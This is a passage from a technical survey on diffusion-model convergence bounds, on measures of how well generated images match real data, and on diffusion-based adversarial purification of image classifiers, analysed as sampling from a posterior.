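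The sampler adds Gaussian noise, which spreads its output over the whole space. Its output therefore falls on the surface with probability 0, while a sample from p falls on it with probability 1. This makes the total variation distance 1, however close the generated images are to real ones, so no better proof could give a useful bound in total variation.

Chen and colleagues instead stop the reverse process slightly early, at a small noise level τ. The target is then p_τ, the distribution of slightly noisy data, which has a density and a Lipschitz score. They bound the total variation distance from q to p_τ and the Wasserstein distance from p_τ to p. The Wasserstein distance is small because the remaining noise moves each image only a short way. The lowest noise level in Ho and colleagues' schedule has a standard deviation of 0.01 per pixel value, or about 1.3 of the 256 brightness levels,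 and moves a CIFAR-10 image by a distance of about 0.55.

This version requires only that the data have bounded support. But the smoothness constant of p_τ grows quickly as τ shrinks, and for images whose norm grows like √d, the number of steps is of order d⁷.

### Reducing the number of steps

Later work has greatly reduced the step count. *Nearly d-Linear Convergence Bounds for Diffusion Models via Stochastic Localization* (Benton, De Bortoli and colleagues, 2023) removed the smoothness assumption while keeping the dependence on d linear. The previous best bound without smoothness grew with d². If the sampler stops with noise of variance δ remaining, the new bound depends on δ only through log²(1/δ), which is about 85 at the lowest noise level above.

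*O(d/T) Convergence Theory for Diffusion Probabilistic Models under Minimal Assumptions* (Li and Yan, 2024) showed that the number of sampling steps needed to reach error ε grows as 1/ε, improving on the earlier 1/ε². *Optimal Convergence Analysis of DDPM for General Distributions* (Jiao, Zhou and Li, 2025) then reduced the dependence on the dimension d to √d for many distributions. Its smoothness condition, which has a constant L, must hold for most of the noisy points but not all of them, and it allows the score to vary more sharply at low noise. For mixtures of Gaussians, L grows only logarithmically.

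The table omits constants and logarithmic factors, so readers can use its last column to compare the bounds but not to predict how many steps a working sampler needs.

| Result | Condition on the data | Steps for error ε | With d = 3,072, L = 1, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Lipschitz score at every noise level | L²d/ε² | 307,200 |
| Benton and colleagues | Finite second moment, early stopping | d/ε² | 307,200 |
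| Li and Yan | Finite second moment | d/ε | 30,720 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Score smooth at most noisy points | √d·min(√d, L)/ε | 554 |

Such improvements have a limit. *Query Lower Bounds for Diffusion Sampling* (2026) proves that, for some distributions, any sampler that can only query estimated scores needs at least about √d queries to get its total variation error even below 0.99.

*High-accuracy and dimension-free sampling with diffusions* (Gatmiry, Chen and Salim, 2026) reduces the dependence on ε much further, with a sampler whose step count grows only as a power of log(1/ε) as ε shrinks. The step count does not depend explicitly on d, but it grows with the squared ratio of the data's radius to the remaining noise, and for images the radius can grow like √d. The result also needs a stronger assumption about the score error.

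The known guarantees are weaker in some respects for deterministic samplers, which follow the probability flow equation. Huang, Huang and Lin (2024), in *Convergence Analysis of Probability Flow ODE for Score-Based Generative Models*, bound the total variation by a multiple of d^(3/4)·√ε_score, assuming the learned score has bounded first and second derivatives. They attribute the better bounds for random samplers to the fresh noise, which limits the accumulation of errors.

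### How much data an accurate score requires

None of these improvements makes the learned score more accurate. A developer can take more steps, but reducing ε_score requires more data or a better network. Benton and colleagues warn that assuming a small score error may leave out much of the practical difficulty.

In *Generative bootstrap processes*, Lin and Han (2026) review the statistical results on convergence. Oko and colleagues (2023) showed that a diffusion model with a suitably chosen neural network estimates smooth densities at nearly the minimax rate in total variation, so no other method could do much better in the worst case. They assumed that the density is bounded away from zero on its support. For densities of limited smoothness, Zhang and colleagues (2024) removed this assumption by using a kernel estimator instead of a neural network. Stéphanovitch and colleagues (2025) proved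 a similar result in Wasserstein distance that covers both random and deterministic samplers.

Even the best possible rate can be extremely slow. For densities with s derivatives in d dimensions, the standard minimax error in total variation falls as n^(−s/(2s+d)), where n is the number of training examples. With s = 2 and d = 3,072, halving the error takes 2^1538 times as many examples. With d = 20, it takes about 4,000 times as many. Explaining why diffusion models work on photographs therefore requires using the structure of the data. *Diffusion Models Are Statistically Optimal for Learning Low-Dimensional Multi-Modal Distributions* (2026) gives such an explanation for an idealized case in which the data lie on several low-dimensional subspaces.

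The bound is also informative only when the score estimates are very accurate. Lin and Han give a version with explicit constants, in which the KL divergence is at most the starting error plus the squared score error integrated over time. Suppose a CIFAR-10 network's noise predictions differ from the ideal ones by a root mean square of 0.01 per pixel value at every noise level, which is 1% of the noise's standard deviation. The squared score error at level t is then 3,072 × 0.01²/(1−α_t). Over the whole of Ho and colleagues' schedule, this adds up to about 3.0 and gives a total variation bound of about 1.2, which is uninformative because total variation never exceeds 1. A bound of 0.1 would require predictions within about 0.0008 of the ideal.

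Nobody can check directly whether a network trained on photographs is that accurate, because its denoising loss equals its score error plus an unknown constant. Comparing the losses of two networks on new images shows which one has the smaller score error, but not how large either error is.

### Average accuracy and uniform accuracy

For purification, the most important part of the third assumption is that the error need only be small on average over noised data, not uniformly over all possible noisy images.

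Suppose that at every noise level there is a region that noised data reach with probability one in a million, and that the squared score error inside it is 100. The region adds

0.000001 × 100 = 0.0001

to the average. If the score is exact everywhere else, ε_score is 0.01, and over a running time of 5.1 the total variation bound from this error is only about 0.016.

The network's score can take any values in such a region and barely change the distribution of generated images. Two samplers that use the same random numbers, and whose scores differ only inside the region, produce identical images unless a path enters it. If the chance of being in the region is one in a million at each of 1,000 steps, a path enters it in at most one run in a thousand. The score's values there therefore change the distribution of generated images by at most 0.001 in total variation.

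Chen and colleagues do not expect trained networks to be accurate everywhere, because the training data contain few or no examples from regions of very low density, and they cite experiments that support this. *Diffusion Models with Heavy-Tailed Targets* (2026) analyses an estimator that sets the score to zero wherever its estimate of the density falls below a threshold, and still bounds its average error. With a score of zero, the reverse process enlarges the image and adds noise without removing any. A purifier built on this estimator could therefore meet the theorem's assumption and still fail to clean an image that stays in a low-density region.

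Stronger assumptions limit the error in rare regions but do not remove it. Gatmiry and colleagues assume that the probability of an error larger than z is at most 2·exp(−z/ε_err), where ε_err sets the scale. With ε_err = 0.01, a region of probability one in a million can have an error of at most 0.15 throughout, whereas the average condition allowed an error of 10. For a region of probability 10^(−1000), the limit rises to about 23.

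Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Langevin Dynamics to Score Function Error*, show what can happen when a sampler starts in a region where a small average error does not guarantee an accurate score. Langevin dynamics is an older sampling method that takes noisy steps along the score of the clean data, without passing through a series of noise levels. Their target is a Gaussian with unit variance centred 7√d from the origin, and almost all of its draws lie within about √d of that centre. They construct a score estimate that is exact more than 5√d from the origin but points back towards the origin within 4√d of it. The target almost never produces a point where the estimate is wrong, so the average error is exponentially small in d.

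A standard Gaussian starting point lies about √d from the origin, well inside the faulty region. The sampler stays there for a time that grows exponentially with d, and its output has almost no overlap with the target. The construction is a worst case, as Cao and colleagues say, but the estimate is smooth and the target is about as simple as possible. They find a similar failure when the sampler starts from the examples used to construct the estimate.

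Diffusion sampling from pure noise avoids this problem because it starts where the learned score is accurate. *Posterior Sampling by Combining Diffusion Models with Annealed Langevin Dynamics* (2025) explains that a small average error keeps the real process close to the ideal one, and so in the region where the average error is informative. This reasoning depends on the starting point being typical of noised data.

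### Generated images, new photographs and chosen inputs

For ordinary generation, the difference between average and uniform accuracy matters little. The sampler starts from noise that its user does not control, and it rarely reaches regions that are rare under p_t. If the average error is small enough, the distribution of its images is close to p.

The theorem also covers a purifier whose inputs are new, unaltered draws from p. Noising them to t* gives exactly p_{t*}, so there is no starting error, and the reverse process runs for a time of only about 0.05 instead of 5.1. The distribution of the outputs is then approximately p. But a purifier also has to return the right output for each input, and the theorem does not guarantee that.

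*Diffusion Models Observe Only Gradients* (2026) shows that part of the score error can move individual images while leaving the distribution at every noise level unchanged. If p were a round Gaussian, for example, an error that rotated every image about the centre would have this effect. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the part of the error that does affect the distribution fell by a factor of roughly 100 during training, while the other part came to make up nearly all of the remaining error. The bound then overstates the harm to generation, but this does not help a purifier that has to preserve the content of a particular image.

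The guarantee may still hold if the inputs change moderately. If the density of the noised inputs is at most M times p_{t*} everywhere, the average squared score error along their reverse paths is at most M times as large as for clean data. For example, if dogs are twice as common among users' inputs as in the data distribution, M is at most 2.

An attacker's changes can be far larger in this sense, even within the usual budget. DiffPure's noise drowns out the perturbation at any single pixel. But a change of 0.063 to all 3,072 pixel values has a length of about 3.5, and along that one direction the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.34. The attack can therefore shift the whole cloud of noisy copies by about ten standard deviations. At a typical noisy copy of the attacked image, the density is then more than 10^22 times the density of noisy copies of the original. (The comparison with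 p_{t*} also depends on every other image, and nobody can compute it for photographs.)

A region that only one in a million noisy copies of the original image would reach can thus contain nearly all the noisy copies of the attacked image. Noisy copies of other photographs mostly lie in different shells and need not reach it either. The theorem allows any score error there, so its guarantee does not cover inputs chosen by an adversary. This does not show that trained networks fail in such regions, but an attacker with access to the purifier can search for inputs that make them fail. Noisy copies of unaltered photographs would almost never reach those regions.

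## How closely generated samples match the data

Nobody can measure a trained network's score error on photographs, so researchers compare many images generated by the model with real ones. Every comparison method misses some kinds of difference, which means a model can do well on one test and badly on another.

### Fréchet distance, precision and recall

For features with mean μ and covariance Σ, the FID between real images (r) and generated ones (g) is

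FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_rΣ_g)^(1/2))

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. If the features, which come from a network called Inception-v3, were Gaussian, this would be the squared Wasserstein distance between them. They are not, and *ROMS-IMLE* (2026) cites earlier work in which two very different distributions count as identical under the Gaussian assumption. The score also has a bias when it comes from a finite number of images. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) notes that this bias depends on the model, so a comparison at a fixed sample size can rank two models in the wrong order.

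A diffusion model can have a better (lower) FID on ImageNet than real images and still match the data less closely by other measures. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) compared 50,000 real validation images with the training set and obtained an FID of 1.68. Several recent diffusion models score lower, including RAE-XL at 1.16. Yang and colleagues then repeated the comparison in six feature spaces, those of Inception and five newer networks, and divided each score by that of the validation images, so that real images score 1. RAE-XL averaged 3.26, and SiT-XL, which has an FID of 2.12, averaged 8.44. In a separate study, people who compared images in pairs preferred real photographs to the images from every generator tested.

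Yang and colleagues also trained generators to minimize the FID directly. This lowered the FID of one generator, JiT-L, from 2.59 with 50 sampling steps to 0.77 with a single step, but its average over the six feature spaces rose from 10.73 to 12.86. A generator's FID can therefore fall while its samples match the data less well in other respects.

*Velocity Scaling in Flow Matching* (2026) defines precision as how often generated images lie near real ones in feature space, and recall as how much of the real distribution the generated images cover. Unrealistic images lower precision, and missing variety lowers recall. In tests by Yang and colleagues, real validation images had a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.66, so a perfect sampler should score about the same, not 1. SiT-XL had 0.81 and 0.60, which suggests that its images are more typical than real photographs and less varied. RAE-XL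 nearly matched the real images, with 0.77 and 0.67. But neither measure tests frequency well, because a region of feature space can count as covered even if the model generates its images far too rarely.

### Likelihood and training on generated images

The likelihood that a model assigns to unseen images is closer to what the theorems bound. If x is a new draw from p, then

E[−log q(x)] = KL(p, q) + H(p)

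where H(p) is the entropy of the data distribution. The entropy is unknown but is the same for every model, so the difference between two models' likelihoods is the difference between their KL divergences from p.

A model with a better likelihood can generate worse images. Ho and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 model on their weighted loss, which bounds the likelihood, and another on the unweighted loss. The first needed at most 3.70 bits to encode each pixel value of an unseen image and had an FID of 13.5. The second needed at most 3.75 bits and had a better FID of 3.2.

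To see how this can happen, suppose a model samples from an excellent image model 1% of the time and outputs pure noise otherwise. It gives every real image at least a hundredth of the probability that the excellent model does, so its log-likelihood is lower by at most log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 bits per image. On CIFAR-10 that is about 0.002 bits per pixel value, far less than the difference of 0.05 above. Likelihood is also insensitive to errors on rare kinds of image. If one kind makes up 1% of the data and the model generates it a tenth as often as it should, the average log-likelihood falls by only about 0.02 bits per image. The drop is severe only if the model never generates that kind, because those images then have zero likelihood.

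Many developers track the denoising loss on unseen images. Marion and Wu found that it can be used to detect when a model starts to memorize, but they note that it correlates poorly with visual quality. In Kaiser and Kollmann's experiments, this loss eventually rose at intermediate noise levels during long training, while the loss on training images kept falling.

A more practical test is to train a classifier on generated images and measure its accuracy on real ones. If q equalled p, the classifier would do as well as one trained on the same number of new real images. *Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Models for Guided Training Data Generation* (2026) follows a typical design by training two ResNet-50 classifiers identically, one on a 100-class subset of ImageNet and the other on a synthetic version of that subset. *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image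 Detection* (2026) reviews studies in which classifiers trained on generated images do worse on real test sets, which suggests that the generated images lack some of the variety of real ones. The loss may differ between classes, since *Beyond Real Data* (2025) found in a CIFAR-10 experiment that a diffusion model captured some classes more faithfully than others. This test detects only the differences that affect classification, which are the ones that matter for a purifier.

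### Detectors of generated images

A detector is a classifier trained to tell generated images from real ones. If generated images followed p exactly, no detector could do better than guessing. More precisely, when half of the test images are real, the best possible detector has an accuracy of

½ + ½·TV(p, q)

so a detector with accuracy a shows that the total variation distance is at least 2a − 1, apart from sampling error. A detector that fails shows little, since a better one might succeed.

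In *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation* (2025), a ResNet-110 distinguished real CIFAR-10 images from those generated by EDM, a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, with over 98% accuracy. This means the total variation distance between the real and generated distributions is above 0.96, close to its maximum of 1.

But a detector may rely on details that people cannot see. In *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images*, Rafi, Rosa and colleagues (2026) report classifiers that could tell original handwritten digits from copies with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.0008 more than 90% of the time. The convergence theorems for data on a lower-dimensional surface guarantee only that samples are close to slightly noisy data, so a model could satisfy them and still produce samples that such a classifier can tell from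 the originals.

Other work confirms that fine pixel statistics are often enough for detection. *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work* cites direct measurements showing that diffusion-generated images differ significantly from real ones at high spatial frequencies. The detector in *FIND* (2026) learns from real images with added Gaussian noise, labeled as synthetic. These noisy images have the same content as the originals, so the detector has to rely on low-level statistics.

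Rafi and colleagues tested whether content differs as well by removing more and more detail from both kinds of image and training new detectors each time. They used 70,000 real faces from the FFHQ dataset at 256 by 256 pixels, and 70,000 faces generated by a latent diffusion model trained on FFHQ. Such a model works on a compressed representation of the image. They kept 20% of the images for testing. The table gives the accuracy of the best detector and the lower bound on total variation that follows from it.

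| What the detector receives | Accuracy | Total variation at least |
|---|---|---|
| Image reduced to 64×64 pixels | 99.5% | 0.99 |
| Image reduced to 16×16 | 73.7% | 0.47 |
| Image reduced to 4×4 | 58.1% | 0.16 |
| Image reduced to one pixel | 54.7% | 0.09 |
| Map of facial regions | 67.8% | 0.36 |
| Positions of 68 facial landmarks | 75.0% | 0.50 |

At 16 by 16 pixels, little fine texture remains, yet the detector still does much better than guessing. The generated faces must therefore differ from real ones in coarse properties such as pose, lighting or colour. The results for facial regions and landmarks also suggest this, but they are weaker evidence because other networks extracted these features, and fine pixel statistics may have affected the extraction.

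Rafi and colleagues treat accuracies of 50–55% as chance. With 28,000 test images, though, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points, so even the accuracy for a single pixel is about 15 standard errors above 50%. The model seems to get the overall distribution of colour slightly wrong.

They found larger differences between ImageNet photographs and images from text-to-image models. At 4 by 4 pixels, a detector still recognized Stable Diffusion's images with about 80% accuracy. But Stable Diffusion was not trained to reproduce ImageNet, so part of this difference comes from its training data. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) reduces the difference in content by generating a counterpart to each of 10,400 real photographs of bears and big cats, using a description of the photograph as the prompt. Detectors trained on these pairs could still separate real from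 generated images within each class, though not perfectly.

### Samples that blend separate modes

Some departures from p are visible, most famously hands with too many fingers. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) traces such images to how a network approximates the score between modes, the separate clusters where p concentrates.

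One experiment used a mixture of three narrow Gaussians on a line, centred at 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. A point halfway between two neighbouring centres is ten standard deviations from both and practically never occurs in the data. A diffusion model trained on 50,000 draws from this mixture generated 100 million samples, some of which fell between the centres. These samples became rarer with more training data, more sampling steps or a greater distance between the centres. In a two-dimensional grid of 25 Gaussians, they appeared only between nearest neighbours.

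Some generated samples blend two modes of the data because the learned score is smoother than the true score. At low noise, the true score changes abruptly halfway between two modes, because points on opposite sides of the midpoint almost certainly belong to different modes. The network learns a more gradual change, so some samples stop between the modes. When Aithal and colleagues ran the same sampler with the true score, no blends appeared. The same tendency towards smooth functions also delays the copying of training images, so a model cannot simply do without it.

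For images, the blending happens in the network's internal representation. Aithal and colleagues trained a model on generated images that each contained at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon. About 5% of the model's outputs contained the same shape twice. Since p gives such images probability zero, this alone makes the total variation distance at least about 0.05. They also trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands. They labelled about 130 of its outputs by eye and found that 40 had missing or extra fingers.

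In *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation by deliberately making the learned score smoother. Penalizing large network weights or using less training data smoothed the score and produced more samples between modes. They then trained models with an added term that discourages excessive smoothness. On images of four playing cards, the share of invalid cards, such as those with the wrong number of symbols, fell from 22% to 2%.

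The rate of invalid samples varies widely between models and datasets. For a mixture of three Gaussians, Bhosale and colleagues found about 0.005% of samples outside the modes. For pictures of chess positions, 71% of the boards from a pixel-based model broke the rules of chess, compared with 12% from a latent diffusion model. The pixel-based model was poor overall, with an FID of 192. Some samples that blend training images are harmless. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) cites a model that combined features of its training images into plausible new ones.

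### Classes in the wrong proportions

A model can also generate realistic images of every class but in the wrong proportions. Khilar (2026), in *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?*, measured this on CIFAR-10, where each of the ten classes makes up 10% of the data. A separate classifier with 98.4% accuracy labelled the generated images. The original model of Ho and colleagues generated 19% frogs and only about 6% each of dogs and ships. EDM was more accurate, with an average relative error of about 10% in class frequency, but it generated too many horses and automobiles and too few birds and deer. A coarser sampler with 256 random steps increased this error, so the network is not the only cause.

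Khilar adjusted the sampler to correct EDM's class proportions, which reduced the average error from 12% to 7%. The FID, computed from 2,500 images, did not reflect this improvement. It was 12.93 before the correction and 12.98 after it.

Khilar also measured when a generated image's class becomes fixed, by pausing generation at various noise levels σ and restarting it 12 times from each paused image. For a typical image, at least 11 of the 12 restarts agreed on whether it showed a vehicle or an animal once σ fell below about 2.4, and on the exact class once σ fell below about 1.1. The wrong proportions became visible between σ = 2.4 and 1.6.

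The classes in CIFAR-10 are equally common, so these results show only that a model can under-produce some of them. There is less direct evidence about cases that are rare in the data. Aithal and colleagues cite work in which diffusion models failed to learn concepts with fewer than 10,000 training examples. The standard measures would also be poor at detecting such a failure. If a model halves the frequency of a case that makes up 1% of the data, the total variation distance changes by only 0.005.

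### Rules between parts of an image

The parts of a photograph obey exact rules, such as the one relating the sun's height to a shadow's length. *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?* (Han, Han and colleagues, 2025) tests whether diffusion models learn such rules, using four sets of simple drawings whose rules are known. One set shows a sun, a pole and the pole's shadow. Its coarse rule is that the shadow falls on the side away from the sun, and its fine rule is that the sun, the top of the pole and the tip of the shadow lie on a straight line.

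The models learned the coarse rules almost perfectly. In 2,000 images for each set, only one broke a coarse rule, although 25% to 42% lacked a required element and were excluded. The fine rules held only approximately. The R² between the measured quantities, which is 1 if the rule holds exactly, was 0.85 for the sun and shadow and 0.57 for two touching circles whose radii should have had a ratio of √2. Only ten of the sun images satisfied the fine rule to within 1%. Han and colleagues saw the same pattern with more training data, higher resolution and newer architectures.

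They attribute the failure to the training objective and prove that a certain two-layer network has a constant error on a rule linking two patches of an image. But that network processes each patch separately, so it cannot respond to the relation between them. Another of their theorems shows that the true score, which minimizes the training objective, does respect the rule. The constant error therefore points to a limit of that network and does not explain why much more flexible networks failed in the experiments.

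### Guidance

Most image generators in public use do not even aim to sample from p. With classifier-free guidance, the sampler runs the network twice at each step, with and without a class label or text prompt c, and exaggerates the difference:

ε̃ = ε_θ(x_t) + w·(ε_θ(x_t, c) − ε_θ(x_t))

With w = 1 this is ordinary sampling from the images that match c. Users usually choose a larger w because the images look better. By Bayes' rule, ε̃ then corresponds to the score of a density proportional to

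p_t(x_t | c)·p_t(c | x_t)^(w−1)

The second factor favours images that clearly belong to c. For example, suppose that 90% of dog photographs are typical, with a probability of 0.99 of being a dog given the image, and that the other 10% are unusual, with a probability of 0.5. Weighting the photographs in this way with w = 3 reduces the share of unusual dogs from 10% to about 3%. (The actual sampler does not follow this weighted distribution exactly, because adding noise to it does not give the weighted distributions at higher noise levels.)

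Guidance deliberately gives up variety to make samples more typical. Marion and Wu note that it improves perceived quality while lowering the likelihood. In Kaiser and Kollmann's toy model, it also widened the gap between how well the model reconstructs training points and how well it reconstructs unseen ones.

A purifier cannot use class guidance in the usual way, because the classifier has not yet determined the input's class. Many of the best published results on ImageNet come from models that receive the class and use guidance, so these results are weak evidence of the quality of an unconditional model in a purifier.

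### Departures that matter to a purifier

Blended modes threaten purification because an image halfway between two classes has no correct label. In the experiment with three Gaussians, the learned score was too smooth in roughly the last 20 of 1,000 steps. DiffPure runs the last 100 steps on CIFAR-10, so it passes through the stage where these blends form. However, the rates above all come from generation that starts from pure noise. A purifier's starting point already contains most of the input image, so blends between very different classes should be less common.

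Errors in a model's class proportions matter more at high noise. At DiffPure's σ of 0.34 on CIFAR-10, the class of a typical generated image is already fixed. The setting of t* = 0.5 on CelebA-HQ corresponds to a σ of about 3.4. At that level, a model's neglect of rare cases affects the result more, adding to the pull towards common classes that even an exact model would have. The noise levels for CIFAR-10 do not carry over directly, since content in larger images survives more noise. Small errors in the relations between features matter only where the label depends on those relations.

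Imperceptible differences in pixel statistics between real and generated images may matter little, even though detectors find them easily. The CIFAR-10 detector's developers passed both kinds of image through an ordinary classifier trained on real ones, and the features of the two sets largely overlapped. But adversarial examples show that imperceptible differences can still be harmful. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* describes a classifier trained on generated images with correct labels and real images with wrong ones. It did poorly on real images, and tests on generated images alone would not have revealed this. Nobody trains a purifier's classifier this way, and a defender can check for milder effects by measuring the classifier's accuracy on unattacked images after purification.

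## Purification as sampling from a posterior

Premise 2 of the purification argument is that a diffusion model started from a noised input returns a sample of the data distribution p near that input. If the score is exact, Bayes' rule gives the distribution of the output. The output is then always an image that could be drawn from p, and it is usually close to the input. But it can belong to the wrong class, even when nobody has altered the input.

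### The posterior theorem

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *DENSEPURE*, proved this for a purifier called DensePure. In their theorem, the reverse process starts at noise level t from the scaled input √α_t·x_a, with no noise added to it. If the score is exact, the density of the output x is proportional to

p(x)·exp(−‖x − x_a‖² / (2σ²))

where σ² = (1−α_t)/α_t is the noise variance relative to the unscaled image.

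The proof uses the fact that the exact reverse process and the forward process have the same joint distribution over all noise levels. So if the reverse process is at y at level t, the probability that it ends at x equals the probability that the noisy image y came from x. By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to p(x) times the density of y given x, and that density is proportional to exp(−‖y − √α_t·x‖²/(2(1−α_t))). Substituting y = √α_t·x_a and cancelling α_t in the exponent gives the formula.

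The output is a draw from the posterior, with p as the prior. The factor p(x) is larger for images that are common in the data, and the Gaussian factor is larger for images close to x_a. The noise level σ sets the balance between them. As σ shrinks, the output concentrates on the images nearest to x_a that have nonzero probability under p. A larger σ flattens the Gaussian factor, so the output's distribution approaches p.

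DiffPure adds noise before it runs the reverse process. In the image's original scale, that process starts from u = x_a + σε, so u replaces x_a in the formula. DensePure's theorem treats x_a itself as if it were already a noisy observation. The two procedures can give very different results at the same σ.

### How the prior removes a perturbation

A Gaussian example, adapted from one in the appendix of Nie and colleagues, shows what the posterior does to an attack. Suppose that along some direction in image space the data have mean μ and standard deviation s. The posterior mean along that direction is then

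(σ²μ + s²u) / (σ² + s²)

If an attacker shifts the input by δ along this direction, the average output shifts by δ·s²/(s² + σ²). At DiffPure's σ of 0.34, less than 1% of the shift remains in a direction where the data's standard deviation s is 0.03, and about 90% remains where s is 1.

The same share of the perturbation survives whether or not the purifier adds noise first, because the noise averages out. The prior removes the perturbation, but only in directions where real images vary less than σ. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, derive a similar pattern for trained networks, in which the reverse process strongly compresses perturbations that point away from the surface near which images lie and mostly preserves perturbations along it.

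### A rare class and a common class

Nguyen and colleagues use data concentrated around −1 and +1 to illustrate how purification can change a label. After noise is added, an input from one side can follow a reverse path to the other side. If one class is rarer, the problem is worse for that class.

Suppose that 10% of the data sit at exactly −1 and 90% at exactly +1, and that the input is an unaltered −1. Given a starting point u, the posterior odds of +1 against −1 are

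9·exp(2u/σ²)

Without added noise, u = −1. At σ = 0.5 the odds of +1 are 9·exp(−8) ≈ 0.003, so the output is +1 about 0.3% of the time. At σ = 1 the odds are 9·exp(−2) ≈ 1.2, so the output is +1 about 55% of the time. More than half of the inputs from the rare class therefore change class at σ = 1, even though the score is exact and no attacker has altered them.

DiffPure adds noise, so u varies around −1. Averaged over u, the chance of a flip is about 9% at σ = 0.5 and 53% at σ = 1. At σ = 0.5, the noise greatly increases the chance of a flip because +1 is more likely than −1 under the posterior once u exceeds −0.27, which happens 7% of the time. At σ = 1, that threshold is −1.1, so +1 is already more likely at u = −1, and the noise slightly reduces the chance of a flip.

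The table compares these procedures with one that returns the value with the highest posterior probability instead of a random sample.

| Procedure | σ | −1 becomes +1 | +1 becomes −1 | Share of all inputs that flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample, no added noise | 0.5 | 0.3% | 0.004% | 0.03% |
| Sample, added noise | 0.5 | 9% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| Most probable value, added noise | 0.5 | 7% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
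| Sample, no added noise | 1 | 55% | 1.5% | 6.8% |
| Sample, added noise | 1 | 53% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Most probable value, added noise | 1 | 54% | 1.8% | 7.0% |

When DiffPure samples with an exact score, a rare −1 flips exactly nine times as often as a common +1, whatever the noise level. To see why, write K(x→x′) for the probability that the purifier turns x into x′, N(u; x) for the density with which x produces the noisy point u, and p_σ(u) for the overall density of u. Then

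p(x)·K(x→x′) = ∫ p(x)·N(u; x)·p(x′)·N(u; x′) / p_σ(u) du

Swapping x and x′ leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so

p(x)·K(x→x′) = p(x′)·K(x′→x)

This property is called detailed balance. Here it gives 0.1·K(−1→+1) = 0.9·K(+1→−1), and hence the factor of nine. (It does not hold without added noise, where the factor at σ = 0.5 is 81.)

The same argument applies to any two groups of images. If one group is a hundred times as common as another, an image in the smaller group is a hundred times as likely to turn into one from the larger group as the reverse. The classes of CIFAR-10 are equally common, so this creates no imbalance between whole classes, but it still affects unusual images within a class, such as a dog that looks much like a typical cat.

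Detailed balance also means that the outputs follow p exactly whenever the inputs do. At σ = 0.5, the purifier mislabels 9% of the rare class, or about 0.9% of all inputs, by moving them from −1 to +1. An equal number move from +1 to −1, so the purified data still have 10% at −1 and 90% at +1. Premise 1 holds perfectly in this example despite these errors, and comparing the purified images as a group with real ones would not reveal them.

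These errors accumulate when purification is repeated. *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (2022) recommends several passes, because a later pass may remove a perturbation that survived an earlier one. But each pass moves the output closer to an ordinary draw from p. After eight passes at σ = 0.5, a −1 in the example has become +1 about 52% of the time.

However, several light passes can do less damage than one heavy pass. Four passes at σ = 0.5 add the same total noise variance as one pass at σ = 1, but they turn −1 into +1 32% of the time, compared with 53% for the single pass. This agrees with *LoRID* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2024), which argues for many loops at low noise because they cause less reconstruction error.

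### The robust region

Xiao and colleagues also asked how far an attacker can move an image before its purified version changes label. To make the question tractable, they replaced the random output with the point of highest posterior density.

Let x_0 be a clean image and x_0′ any image that the classifier labels differently. Comparing their posterior densities and taking logarithms shows that x_0 has the higher density if

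(x_a − x_0)·(x_0′ − x_0) < σ²·log(p(x_0)/p(x_0′)) + ‖x_0′ − x_0‖²/2

Dividing by the distance D between the two images makes the condition easier to read. The perturbation may move the input towards x_0′ by at most

D/2 + (σ²/D)·log(p(x_0)/p(x_0′))

If the two images have equal density under p, the boundary lies halfway between them. If x_0 has higher density, the boundary moves towards x_0′, and more noise moves it further in that direction.

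The condition for each rival x_0′ holds on one side of a flat boundary, so the inputs that satisfy it for every rival form a convex set around x_0. The purifier can return any image with the right label, not just x_0, so the robust region is the union of the convex sets around all images with that label. Xiao and colleagues point out that this union can extend much further than a single ball around x_0.

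The condition is demanding, however, because the attacked image x_a is one of the rivals. The classifier labels it wrongly, and it has the advantage of lying at distance zero from the input. Setting x_0′ = x_a and writing δ for the perturbation turns the condition into

log(p(x_0)/p(x_a)) > ‖δ‖²/(2σ²)

So the clean image, or another correctly labelled image near the input, must have a higher density than the attacked image, by a margin that grows with the square of the perturbation's size. The theorem assumes, but does not prove, that attacked images have such low density. This assumption is a version of premise 3.

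### Samples, averages and densest points

A purifier can draw a sample from the posterior, take its mean or find its densest point. These choices can lead to different labels.

Each sample is an image that p can produce, drawn at random from the posterior. The probability that its label is correct is the share of the posterior in the right class.

An ideal denoiser returns the posterior mean in a single step. This mean need not be a possible image. In the two-class example at σ = 1 without added noise, it is about 0.1, a value that never occurs in the data. For photographs, it is a blurred average. But the mean is closer to the original, on average, than a posterior sample is. Given the noisy image, the original and a posterior sample are independent draws from the same distribution, so the expected squared distance between them is exactly twice the expected squared distance from the original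 to the mean.

*ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compares samplers on unattacked CIFAR-10 images noised as in DiffPure. A one-step deterministic denoiser, which estimates the posterior mean, gave 91.8% accuracy. With 100 steps, the usual random sampler gave 90.5% and a deterministic sampler gave 93.5%. At this noise level, the blur in the mean evidently does little harm to classification.

Xiao and colleagues found a related effect in certified accuracy, which fell with more sampling steps when they purified each image only once. They suggest that the added randomness more often put the output in a region with the wrong label. When they took a majority vote over many samples, more steps improved accuracy.

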